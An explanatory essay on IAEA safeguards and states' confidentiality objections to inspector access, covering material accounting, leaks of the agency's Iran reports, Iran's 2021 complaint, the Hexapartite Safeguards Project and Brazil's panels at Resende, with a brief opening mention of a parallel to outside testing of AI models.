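# Security and confidentiality objections to IAEA inspector access, and their parallel in AI evaluation

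## What IAEA inspectors do and what they can learn

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental body in Vienna, founded in 1957, that promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. These checks, called safeguards, are the inspections, measurements and audits of records that the agency uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In 2024, the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025).

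Some states and companies refuse or limit access for these visits, objecting that an outsider in the plant will learn things that should stay secret. Developers of AI models now raise a similar objection to outside testers who ask to see how a model works inside. The strength of the objection depends on what inspectors ask for, what else they notice, and who would gain if that information got out.

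### Why the agency inspects

Nuclear power and nuclear weapons share materials and much of their machinery. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that fissions easily, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to roughly 90%. Centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium-235 from the heavier isotope, can produce either. A state that enriches uranium for reactor fuel therefore has much of what it would need for a bomb, and without inspection its neighbours would have to trust its promise to stop at 5%.

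The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards. The model text for the safeguards agreements is INFCIRC/153, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Its stated objective is the "timely detection" of any diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material (roughly, enough for one bomb), and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Inspectors can report what they find to IAEA headquarters in Vienna, but they have no power to stop a diversion and may not operate a plant or give orders to its staff.

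### Three kinds of agreement

The NPT obliges states without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities under safeguards, wherever the state has jurisdiction or control. The agreement covers undeclared as well as declared material, but during routine inspections, inspectors have access only to agreed "strategic points" and to the accounting and operating records.

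That limit mattered when undeclared nuclear work came to light at undeclared places in some states with comprehensive agreements, as the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) recounts. The best-known case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) says the protocol gives inspectors broader access to information and locations than a comprehensive agreement does. A state that adopts a protocol gives the IAEA a map of each nuclear site with a description of every building, the location of related research even where no nuclear material is present, details of certain manufacturing (such as centrifuge rotor tubes) and its nuclear plans for the next ten years.

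States choose whether to adopt the protocol. By the IAEA's count, 144 had a protocol in force in mid-2025, and 138 of those also had comprehensive agreements. A state must have both in force before the agency can reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. In June 2026 the European Union noted that the agency had reached that conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating the other 63.

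The five nuclear-weapon states sit outside all this. The NPT does not oblige them to accept safeguards, but each has signed a voluntary offer agreement, under which it lists civil facilities and the IAEA picks some to inspect. One motive was to calm fears that inspection would put the nuclear industries of other countries at a commercial disadvantage, so business worries about safeguards are old enough to have helped produce a whole class of agreement. These states also keep a national-security exclusion, a right to hold places and information back. (An older type of agreement, covering only listed items, survives in a few states outside the NPT.)

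### How the checking works

The state first sends the IAEA design information for each plant: its purpose, capacity and location, the general layout of the equipment that handles nuclear material, the route the material takes, and the procedures for counting it. Inspectors then visit to check whether the plant matches this information. Originally a state could wait to send it until 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant. Since 1992 the agency has asked for the first design details as soon as the state decides to build.

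Next comes accounting, which INFCIRC/153 ranks as the most important measure of all. The operator divides the plant into areas, keeps a running book of what enters and leaves each one, and periodically stops to measure what is really there. The difference has a name:

material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + receipts − shipments) − closing inventory

Suppose an area starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg. Its books then show 1,020 kg. If the physical count finds 1,017 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. The difference may be harmless, because scales drift and uranium sticks to the inside of pipes, so the agency must state the margin of error alongside the figure. A gap well outside that margin needs an explanation.

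On routine inspections, the agency's staff check those books by comparing reports with plant records, weighing containers, measuring enrichment through container walls with radiation detectors, and taking small samples for the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna. They give a week's notice for most plants and 24 hours where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and they may make some visits without notice. INFCIRC/153 also caps inspectors' time. For a low-enrichment plint, the cap is 100 person-days a year plus 0.4 for each "effective kilogram", a unit that weights uranium by how enriched it is. A plant handling 100 effective kilograms a year could therefore be inspected for at most 140 person-days, which is plenty of time for inspectors to get to know the building but far too little to watch it continuously.

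The most sensitive visits are to the cascade halls, where centrifuges are connected in long series. An operator could in principle use the cascades to enrich uranium further than declared, then restore the original setup before the next scheduled inspection. To guard against this at plants declared to enrich to 5% or less, the agency makes a small number of short-notice visits to the hall, where inspectors look around, measure radiation, take samples and check seals under conditions meant to protect the technology.

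Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A seal is a tag that shows whether someone has opened a container, but it does not lock the container. Newer seals have an electronic circuit that logs every opening. Where the state agrees, equipment in the plant can transmit its data directly to the agency. These tools help maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where verified material or equipment is. If inspectors measured and sealed a drum last year, they can check the seal this year instead of measuring the drum again. If the record is broken, they have to measure again, and if the drum may have left the building, they have to find it first.

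Iran is the current example. Inspectors have not returned to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Al-Monitor (2026) reported a year later that Iran had still not told the agency what had happened to its enriched uranium, some of it enriched up to 60%, and that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge over all the declared material at those sites.

Inspectors also take environmental swabs by wiping equipment and walls with ultraclean cloth. Nuclear work leaves microscopic traces, and laboratory analysts can tell from them what material people handled in a room, sometimes long after the work has ended. Because the method is so sensitive, inspectors work in pairs, with only one touching the cloth, and first swab their own hands and clothes to check for traces carried in from elsewhere. A state that wants to keep its activities secret, whether they are illicit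 or only sensitive, therefore has more reason to worry about swabs than about a visual inspection.

Under an Additional Protocol, inspectors can make visits called complementary access to any place on a nuclear site, and to other locations to settle a question about what the state has declared. They give written reasons and normally 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site for an inspection. The agency may not use these visits "mechanistically or systematically". The state can also ask for managed access, which keeps specified sensitive things out of view while still letting inspectors answer their question.

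### Safety, security and safeguards

People outside the field often confuse safety, security and safeguards. Safety means preventing accidents and keeping radiation away from workers and neighbours. Security concerns people who intend harm, such as thieves and saboteurs, and relies on physical protection, which includes guards, barriers and secrecy about both. Safeguards concern the state itself, which might divert the material. Security and safeguards can help each other, since an operator who can account for every kilogram will notice a theft sooner. But they conflict over who should know what. A security officer wants as few people as possible to know where the plutonium is, how much there is and when it will move. An inspector has to know exactly these things, does not answer to the security officer, and leaves with the knowledge. The preamble to the model Additional Protocol recalls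 that the agency must respect physical protection and other security provisions, and must take every precaution to protect secrets it learns.

### What could leak from an enrichment plant

An enrichment plant is the hardest case because it holds almost every kind of secret. The state must hand over some of the information described below, and an inspector would learn other parts of it just by being there.

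- Layout. The agency receives site maps, building descriptions and the arrangement of the main equipment. The details would help a saboteur, and they would help an enemy air force choose which building to hit and with what. Satellites already photograph the roofs, so the extra harm lies in what is underneath them.
- Guard routines. The agency has no need of these, and they are not among the design information or records that INFCIRC/153 lists. But an inspector who passes through the gates twenty times will know roughly how many guards there are and when the shift changes. That is useful to a saboteur or a thief and to hardly anyone else.
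- Centrifuge design. The dimensions and materials of the rotor, and the way the machines connect, could save a competitor years of development. They could do the same for a would-be proliferator, which makes them proliferation-sensitive information as well as a trade secret. Inspectors can do their job without opening a machine, though anyone standing in the hall can see how tall the casings are and count them.
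- Output. A competitor could work out something about costs and spare capacity. A hostile government could estimate how quickly the plant might make material for a bomb, and so how soon to attack. Output is also the very thing inspectors come to verify, so a state can ask them to keep it confidential but cannot sensibly ask them not to know it.
- Staff names. The state must say who is responsible for material accounting, and inspectors deal in person with managers and escorts. A rival firm might want to hire these people, and a proliferator might want to recruit them. A hostile intelligence service might want to kill them, as has happened to nuclear scientists in Iran.

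The secrets also differ in how easily a state can limit the damage from a leak. A plant manager who fears a leak can change the guard rota within a week. Moving a centrifuge hall would take years, and nobody can take back a rotor design once a proliferator has it. A blanket appeal to "sensitive information" hides these differences, so a state that makes one should have to say which kind it means.

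### The objection as an argument

Put generally, with X standing for whatever the state or company wants to keep secret, the case for refusing access runs like this:

1. Access would reveal X.
2. Disclosure of X would do serious harm.
3. The inspectorate cannot be relied on to keep X to itself.
4. Nothing short of refusal would protect X.

Refusing access is justified only if all four hold. If inspectors would never see X, or if its release would merely embarrass someone, refusing protects nothing. If the agency keeps secrets well, it can learn X without harm. If a screen over a control panel would protect X, the state should put one up and let the inspectors in.

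The disputes depend on different premises. Hardly anyone doubts that a leaked centrifuge design would do harm, so the dispute over centrifuges is mainly about premise 4, whether special visiting arrangements can protect the design. Premise 1 deserves more scrutiny when a government keeps inspectors out of a military base, because a few swabs from one building need not reveal what happens in the next. Objections based on fear of attack depend on premises 2 and 3. According to the IAEA (2026), Iran replied to a request for reports and access in February 2026 by saying that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made the normal implementation of safeguards legally untenable. After the bombing, Iran hardly needs to prove that an attack would be harmful, but it would still have to show that an attacker learns something new through inspectors.

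Even a sound argument of this form shows only that X can't be protected without refusing access. It doesn't show that protecting X justifies the consequences of refusal, which can be serious. In January 2026, the agency warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted. By November, inspectors were still shut out of the bombed sites and of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let them see, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

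## What the Agency must keep confidential

The IAEA and its staff work under strict duties of secrecy, which on paper makes them unlikely to reveal a state's secrets. There is also little public evidence that inspectors have given away a plant's technical secrets. Both points weaken the case of a state that keeps inspectors out to protect its secrets, since that case depends partly on the claim that the agency would reveal them. But the agency also has to report to governments, and its confidential reports on Iran have repeatedly appeared in the press before those governments met to discuss them.

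### The duties

Nobody seriously disputes what the rules are. Kazem Gharibabadi, then Iran's ambassador to the agency, collected most of them in a long letter of complaint to Director General Rafael Grossi. The IAEA published the letter as INFCIRC/954, *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021).

The oldest rule, Article VII.F of the agency's founding Statute, forbids the Director General and the staff from disclosing "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their official duties, "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency". That qualification matters because the staff's responsibilities include helping the Board of Governors, the agency's 35-country governing body, judge whether states are keeping their agreements. Gharibabadi's quotation of the article omits the qualification, but IRNA (2021), Iran's state news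 agency, printed it later that year.

INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement, sets more exact rules. Paragraph 5 obliges the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not publish what it learns under the agreement, or pass it to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. It may give "specific information" to the Board and to staff who need it for their safeguards work, but only as much as the agency needs to do its job. It may also publish "summarized information" about nuclear material if the Board so decides and the states directly concerned agree.

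Paragraph 8 of the model, which the IAEA published as *The Structure and Content of Agreements*, allows the agency to require only the minimum information it needs. A state can also ask inspectors to read especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises, so that it does not have to send the drawings to Vienna. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has a procedure for companies that want this, and it considers the agency's duty of secrecy when deciding their requests. Information that the NRC withholds from the public is not automatically withheld from the agency. Paragraph 9 requires the agency to arrange its visits so as to protect any secrets the inspectors come across. These limits on collection are probably the best protection, because the agency cannot leak information it never had.

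The Additional Protocol gave the agency much more information, and states wanted firmer promises of confidentiality in return. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces how states obtained them. The first two drafts had no article on confidentiality. The third included a promise of "a stringent regime", but Japan objected in July 1996 that it provided no mechanism for keeping that promise, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention had a whole annex on confidentiality. Germany wanted every member state to treat a leak by an agency employee as a breach of its own secrecy laws. Korea proposed an independent commission of a few states to oversee the rules.

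The secretariat (the agency's own staff) agreed to tighten the rules but argued that practical measures would need constant updating and should stay out of the treaty text. The negotiators largely accepted this. Article 15 of the protocol requires a stringent regime that covers the handling of confidential information, the conditions of staff employment and the procedures after a breach. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically. The negotiators left the secretariat and the Board to decide what should happen after a breach and who should act.

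The regime dates from 1997. The secretariat described it in a paper, GOV/2897, which the Board generally endorsed that March while asking for more detail. After a group of experts met in November, the secretariat produced a supplement, GOV/2959, which the Board adopted. According to Gharibabadi's account of the two papers, a state may ask the agency to classify a particular document as safeguards confidential, and the agency may not declassify it without that state's consent.

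The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how the safeguards department now protects its information. The department classifies the information, gives staff access only to what they need to know, and keeps the more highly classified material on a network not connected to the internet. It also trains staff in security and tests whether the training has worked.

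Staff Regulation 1.06 forbids staff to disclose non-public information they know through their position to any person or government, except in the course of their duties or with the Director General's authorisation. They also may not use it for private advantage. These obligations "shall not cease upon separation" from the agency, and departing staff have to affirm that they hold no confidential safeguards documents. The obligations are harder to enforce against former staff. Brazil pointed out in 1996 how difficult it would be to prosecute an inspector who had already left, and the agency cannot dismiss someone who has retired.

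### From the inspector to the newspaper

All these duties bind the agency and its staff, but the agency must also give the Board the facts it needs to decide whether a state is complying. The Board's members are governments, and in Iran's case they include the United States, which has bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Rules about staff conduct cannot stop a hostile government on the Board from reading what the agency is obliged to report.

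The quarterly report of February 2026 shows how quickly safeguards information can become public. Inspectors' measurements first go into the safeguards department's files, which are protected by the access controls described above. Every three months the Director General draws on those files, and on letters exchanged with Iran, to write a report for the Board. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) is dated 27 February and went to the Board and the United Nations Security Council at the same time. The same day, *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026), a Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail, described its contents, including the agency's interest in near-bomb-grade uranium stored at Isfahan. The Board was not due to meet until the following week.

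Newsday also published wording from Iran's private letter of 2 February, which rejected normal safeguards as untenable and was cited in the confidential report. Gharibabadi had insisted years earlier that all letters between Iran and the agency were confidential. But the agency had a reason to cite this one, because the Board could hardly judge Iran's refusal without knowing Iran's stated grounds.

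Iran has complained of other leaks. As early as September 2005, it said that Western media always had the reports before the Board met, and asked the agency to bear in mind the threat of armed attack on Iranian plants. Late in 2020 it promised legal action over another leak, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*. Reuters had reported Iran's plan to install three more cascades of an advanced centrifuge, the IR-2m, in the underground plant at Natanz. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and the major powers allowed only the older IR-1 there.

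The leaks are well documented, but it is less clear who was responsible for them. A Board report reaches dozens of delegations within hours, and any of them could pass it on. Iran mostly blames the distribution system and the member states that use it. If a diplomat gives a report to a journalist, the agency has not necessarily broken paragraph 5, because that paragraph allows it to inform the Board. This distinction may matter little to a state whose uranium stocks are reported in a newspaper. But it may explain why in 2010, five years after Iran's first complaint, Rosenthal and colleagues at an American government laboratory knew of no case in which the agency had violated its duty. Spain had also said during the 1996 negotiations that there had never been a problem.

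The leaked reports contain quantities of uranium, enrichment levels, the condition of plants and sometimes plans for new machines. This information would interest a rival or an enemy government, though that doesn't show it has ever helped an attacker. It is very different from rotor drawings or guard schedules, and Iran's letter does not allege that either has leaked. The record of leaks therefore gives a state good reason to expect that its output will become known, but not much reason to expect the same of its centrifuge designs.

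The IAEA's reports often stay officially confidential for only a short time. The agency marked its 3 September 2025 report on Iran "For official use only". Grossi addressed the Board on 8 September (IAEA, 2025), and the report is now on the agency's website. Leaking such a report mainly makes it public sooner than it would have been anyway. This weakens Iran's complaint about early leaks, but not its complaint that the agency publishes the reports at all.

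### Iran's complaint of 2021

INFCIRC/954 makes both complaints, and several more. They differ a good deal in merit.

Gharibabadi first objected that the agency's reports were too detailed. They listed nuclear material in gram quantities and included information on how Iran built and operated its plants. He argued that the reports should contain only "summarized information", which a technical annex to Iran's agreement describes as a list of facilities and the amounts and types of nuclear material in effective kilograms.

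Gharibabadi's reading of paragraph 5 is weak because it applies the standard for the public to a briefing for governments. The word "summarized" appears in the exception for publication, while the exception for the Board allows "specific information" if the Agency needs to give it.

It would also leave the Board unable to see what it most needs to see. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the conversion is:

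effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × (enrichment)²

The Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when Israel attacked in June 2025. If all of it was at 60%, that is 440.9 × 0.6², or about 159 effective kilograms. A stock of 3,970 kg at 20% gives the same figure, since 3,970 × 0.2² is also about 159. Both stocks count as highly enriched uranium, so a reader could not tell them apart from a summary that gave only the type and the effective kilograms, even though the 60% stock is close to weapons grade and the 20% stock is further from it.

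Iran also objected to how widely the agency shared its reports, which it distributes through GovAtom, a website for member governments. Iran said the site had more than 1,000 users from all the member states, including people who had left their diplomatic missions but still had working accounts. It wanted the agency to send the reports only to Board members. It also complained that the Security Council released them before the Board had decided to release them.

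If the old accounts were still open, the agency should have closed them, with no loss to the Board. Cutting off the other member states is harder to defend, because the Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to all of them. It would reduce the number of possible leakers but might not reduce leaks, because several of the governments Iran most distrusts regularly sit on the Board.

Iran had a better legal case on publication. The Board decides when to make the reports public, but paragraph 5 requires the consent of the state concerned before even a summary can be published, and Iran said that it had not agreed. Even if paragraph 5 covers only figures on nuclear material, as a defender of the agency could argue, the general ban on publishing would seem to cover findings about a state's conduct. The more practical defence is that a state under investigation should not be able to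 stop the public from learning of it. That is a good reason to want a different rule, but the current one requires the state's consent.

The complaint about former officials named only Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, whom Iran had repeatedly accused of breaching confidentiality. Iran requested an investigation and asked whether former officials could still use GovAtom. The letter gives no example of a secret he revealed, so it does not substantiate the accusation. Staff Regulation 1.06 covers information "which has not been made public", so a retired official does not break it merely by making informed comments on a published report.

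Gharibabadi proposed 13 remedies, including a confidentiality commission that would monitor how well the agency kept secrets, settle disputes and recommend improvements. He credited the model to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the inspectorate for the chemical weapons treaty. That treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* has a section on breaches and alleged breaches.

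Korea had proposed much the same thing in 1996 and had no interest in obstructing inspections in Iran, so the proposal is hard to dismiss as a delaying tactic. A commission could usefully examine a complaint against a named former official, where there is a rule to apply and a person to question. It would have more trouble with leaked Board reports, since the suspects would be governments and the witnesses would be journalists protecting their sources. Some of Gharibabadi's other remedies went much too far. He wanted the agency to leave out of its reports and briefings "any detailed information on the results of the verification activities in Iran", which would have protected Iran's secrets by making the Board take the agency's conclusions on trust.

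### Why the Board gets so much detail

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) recounts that in November 2024 the Board requested a comprehensive assessment of possible undeclared nuclear material in Iran, with a "full account" of Iran's cooperation, based on all the information available. The resulting report, dated 31 May 2025, ran to 22 pages. On 12 June the Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Governments should not make such a serious decision from a summary alone, and those that doubt the case need the detail at least as much as those that already believe it.

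An accused state may also want to see more of the agency's evidence. Iran's reply to the May report, the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), objected repeatedly that the agency had made new allegations without supporting documents. As proof of its cooperation, Iran cited the agency's own figures, which show that 493 of the 682 inspections in 2024 in states with comprehensive safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force were in Iran. Iran could say, without contradiction, that it only wants less detail circulated and more evidence shared in private. But a reader who has only the agency's conclusions cannot judge Iran's rebuttal.

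Some outsiders think the agency says too little. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2017), a Washington think tank, wanted enough openness for the international community to follow how the agency meets its obligations and spends its money, while protecting confidential data. McIntosh and Burr complained in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* that some documents available in American and British archives remained closed in Vienna. The agency had also kept its 1996 policy on transparency secret.

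The agency's public statements about confidentiality do not really address Iran's main point. In 1996 the secretariat promised better physical protection of information and stronger staff rules, and noted that international law would settle any claim if the agency broke its obligations. The agency's 2025 account is mostly about keeping out hackers and intruders with new alarms, door controls and equipment to detect cyberattacks. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they do not stop a delegation from giving a reporter a report that the agency properly sent out.

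### Agency documents in Iranian hands

In the May 2025 report, the agency also told its members that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had "actively collected and analysed" highly confidential agency documents. Asked about this in June, Grossi said that the matter dated back a few years and that the documents belonged to the agency, according to *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. When a reporter asked whether they were Iranian papers that Israel had seized and passed to the agency, Grossi said no and referred to documents from member states and the agency's own assessments.

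Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) write in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the documents included questions the Agency intended to ask in upcoming inspections. If so, the harm is that officials who know the questions in advance can agree on their answers and may have time to clean a room before inspectors swab it.

Iran called the accusation slander, said that the agency had presented no proof, and demanded that it withdraw the claim. The agency has not published the evidence, and its report did not explain how Iran got the documents. They could have come from a spy, a hacked computer or a careless delegation. Each would reveal a different weakness, and only some of those would be the agency's fault. The agency's firm statement still deserves some weight, because an inspectorate has little to gain from announcing that it lost its own secrets.

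If the accusation is true, it is better evidence that the agency cannot keep secrets than anything in Iran's 2021 letter. It would support Iran's argument, even though Iran itself would have read the stolen papers. Other governments would have more reason to worry, especially any that had given the agency intelligence about Iran and assumed that Iran would never see it.

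## Trade secrets in centrifuge plants

A state that doubts the agency will keep its secrets can still admit inspectors if they can do their job without learning them. Governments argued for more than a decade over how to arrange this at centrifuge plants. In 1983 they settled on short-notice visits to the cascade halls, which the agency still makes. Brazil resisted this kind of full visual access in 2004, when it put panels around its centrifuges.

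### What is in the hall

Uranium reaches an enrichment plant in steel cylinders as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when heated. Workers attach the cylinders to feed stations, and pipes carry the gas to centrifuges in the cascade halls. The centrifuges separate it into the product, which has more uranium-235 than the feed, and the tails, which have less. Both flow to withdrawal stations and fill other cylinders. Inspectors can count, weigh and sample the cylinders without seeing a centrifuge.

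One centrifuge raises the enrichment only slightly, so operators link them in cascades. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) describes a reference plant with about 80,000 machines in 80 cascades, enough to fuel some 30 large reactors. Each cascade takes natural uranium to about 5% in eleven stages. If the operator fed that product into a second cascade of the same kind, it would come out at 33.6%, and a third would take it to 94%, which is weapons grade. The operator could use the same machines throughout and would only have to reroute pipes and add points to feed in and withdraw gas.

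An inspector who never enters the cascade hall could miss that work. Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981), in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, judged that frequent access to the cascade floor would give inspectors most of the information they wanted, but could expose more technology than access anywhere else in the building.

*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) states that the IAEA does not need to verify the internal details of rotors, bearings and housings. Inspectors do need to walk the hall from end to end and trace the headers, the large pipes that serve the cascades. The conflict with trade secrecy comes from what else they see on the way, such as the small pipes around each machine and the displays that show how the process is running.

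### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

The agency ran into the problem at Almelo in the Netherlands, where Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium, had a centrifuge plant. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of interviews from PNNL, an American government laboratory, a former agency official recalls that inspectors asked to enter the centrifuge hall and were refused. They could work outside the hall, but from there the agency could not assure anyone that the plant was not enriching further than declared.

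In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate. The six were Australia, Japan, the United States and the three Urenco partners. They finished the project in March 1983.

West Germany and Japan disagreed with the United States over whether NPT safeguards should deal with undeclared material and activities. The answer mattered for how much access inspectors needed. They could check every declared cylinder outside the cascade hall, so they had little reason to enter it if safeguards covered only declared material.

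The Urenco partners also disagreed with each other. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, reconstructs their disagreements from documents released by the American, British and German governments. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands spent much of the first year trying to form a common position, sometimes with no success. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would carry out a threat to agree inspection terms for the Almelo plant on their own. Walker concedes that the partnership probably delayed a settlement for Almelo, but thinks it was worth the delay because shared ownership of enrichment is itself some protection against proliferation.

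The participants had many alternatives to consider. For an American plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio, Gordon and colleagues started with 290 combinations of instrument, location and purpose, and reduced them to ten candidate strategies. The least intrusive put radiation monitors on the roof or behind ports in the walls. Another put the monitors in the overhead crane bays, where a few cameras could watch them. Inspectors could also install monitors among the cascades and return every three to twelve months to check them, or carry portable instruments through the hall between once a week and once a month.

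In one variant, plant staff would carry the agency's sealed instruments around the hall while the inspector waited outside, and electronic devices would confirm the location of each reading. Gordon and colleagues dropped a simpler version, in which an employee would carry a video camera wherever the inspector directed, because the operator would control the camera and could film the wrong pipe. The researchers had not yet established that any of the ten strategies would work, and warned that some might be impractical.

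Menzel reports in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that the participants considered "limited-frequency unannounced access" the best solution for commercial centrifuge plants in NPT states. Limiting how often inspectors enter protects the operator's technology, and making the visits unannounced compensates for their low frequency.

Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006) give the main terms in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*. Operators agreed to let inspectors into the cascade halls within two hours of a request, which inspectors could make during a routine inspection or after arriving unannounced on a random day. The industry measures enrichment effort in tonnes of separative work, and a plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes a year can fuel seven or eight large reactors. For plants up to about that size, the participants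 expected 4 to 12 visits a year inside the halls and 12 to 15 outside them. Durst and colleagues put the actual number inside the halls at 4 to 14 a year.

Once inside, inspectors may look for unreported feed or withdrawal equipment and for cascades connected in series. The agency's criteria provide for radiation measurements, swabs and gas samples from the hall, but operators seldom allow gas samples. National authorities generally keep cameras out. Inspectors spot changes in the pipework by comparing it with an album of reference photographs. The album stays at the plant in a cabinet that both the agency and the national authorities seal.

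Sites can also fix the route inspectors take. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) suggests routes that keep the technology out of view but let inspectors see the piping. Operators may use curtains or covers only where restricting access to the location would not protect the secret well enough.

The two hours are also a compromise. An operator can use them to switch off displays and close up a machine that is open for repair, but would struggle to dismantle an illicit connection between cascades and clean up in that time. The arrangement is weaker where inspectors can come only at certain times, and Durst and colleagues note that some countries do not allow these visits at night, at weekends or on holidays.

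### How surprise replaces constant presence

Suppose an operator needs 30 days to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, and the altered pipework stays in place throughout. Inspectors visit on 12 days of the year, chosen at random. Each visit has a 30 in 365 chance of falling within those 30 days, so the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − 30/365)¹² ≈ 64%

An operator who tried this in two successive years would have only about a one-in-eight chance of escaping detection both times. An inspector stationed permanently in the hall would be more likely to detect it, but would also have all year to study the machines.

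The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that inspectors notice any evidence of cheating present during a visit and that nobody at the plant can predict when they will come. Even so, 64% may not meet the "high confidence" that the agency wants for highly enriched uranium, which it aims to detect within a month. The result also depends heavily on how long the cheating takes. If the operator needed only three days, inspectors making the same 12 visits would have about a 9% chance of catching the cheating.

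Boyer and colleagues apply the same formula to undeclared feed, a kind of cheating that the Hexapartite participants had not addressed. The operator brings in uranium that appears in no records, enriches it to the usual level and takes it away. The cascades look normal, so inspectors have to look for the extra cylinders at the feed and withdrawal stations. In their example, an operator who has understated the plant's capacity by 20% needs 19 days to make a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium, and avoids the 14 days of the annual inventory check. Inspectors would need 13 random visits for a 50% chance of finding the cylinders. In 2006 the agency was visiting centrifuge plants as many as 17 to 21 times a year, but had no way to detect undeclared feed.

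### Brazil's panels at Resende

Brazil's plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, uses centrifuges that the Brazilian Navy developed and built. Inspectors who visited during construction in early 2004 found parts of the site and its equipment covered, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*. Brazilian officials acknowledged this and said Brazil did not have to disclose every detail of the process. The Arms Control Association reported that in April inspectors could watch uranium arrive and leave but could not see many of the centrifuge components.

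Brazil's commercial reason was that its centrifuges had two magnetic bearings instead of one, which it said gave it a significant advantage over competitors. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* adds that Brazil reportedly feared it could not cover the equipment in two hours. That is a fair objection to the Hexapartite terms, which suit a plant that can hide its secrets at short notice, but it supports installing permanent screens rather than keeping inspectors out.

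The Brazilian government resented being suspected. The foreign ministry said in a note that Brazil had complied with safeguards since 1994 and that nobody had ever raised doubts about it, according to Agência Brasil's *Foreign Ministry releases note uranium plant and refutes comparison rogue states* (2004). In October the science minister, Eduardo Campos, promised to help the IAEA inspect while protecting Brazilian technology "as all countries in the world do", according to Agência Brasil's *Brazil is open to inspection of nuclear facilities* (2004).

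Critics doubted that the technology needed this much protection. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American think tank, pointed out that the agency was already inspecting ten other centrifuge facilities. If their owners could accept inspections, Brazil needed to explain why its machines were different. The bearings may have been a sufficient reason, if an inspector could learn something about them from outside the machine.

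Others suspected that Brazil was hiding where the design came from. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* called it unlikely that Brazil feared the agency would reveal industrial secrets. It cited evidence that experts had helped Brazil, including Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German company that had developed centrifuges for Urenco. Brazil arrested Schaab in 1996, when Germany wanted to prosecute him for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq. If Brazil had copied Urenco's design, an inspector who knew Urenco's machines might have recognised it.

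That evidence is circumstantial, and the panels would have served either purpose. But if the suspicion was right, the panels were protecting Brazil from embarrassment and possibly from legal claims, which is a much weaker reason to restrict an inspection. The agency would also want to know where the design came from, because whoever supplied Brazil might have supplied others.

The agency accepted restrictions for a trial visit. Three inspectors spent 19 October at the plant, where they could see the pipes and valves but panels hid other components. They were to judge whether the restrictions would impede their work, according to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). Odair Dias Gonçalves, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, said the visit would show them whether the plant matched the design information Brazil had sent. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach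 Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that inspectors returned on 16 November to check what Brazil had told them about its next steps towards enrichment.

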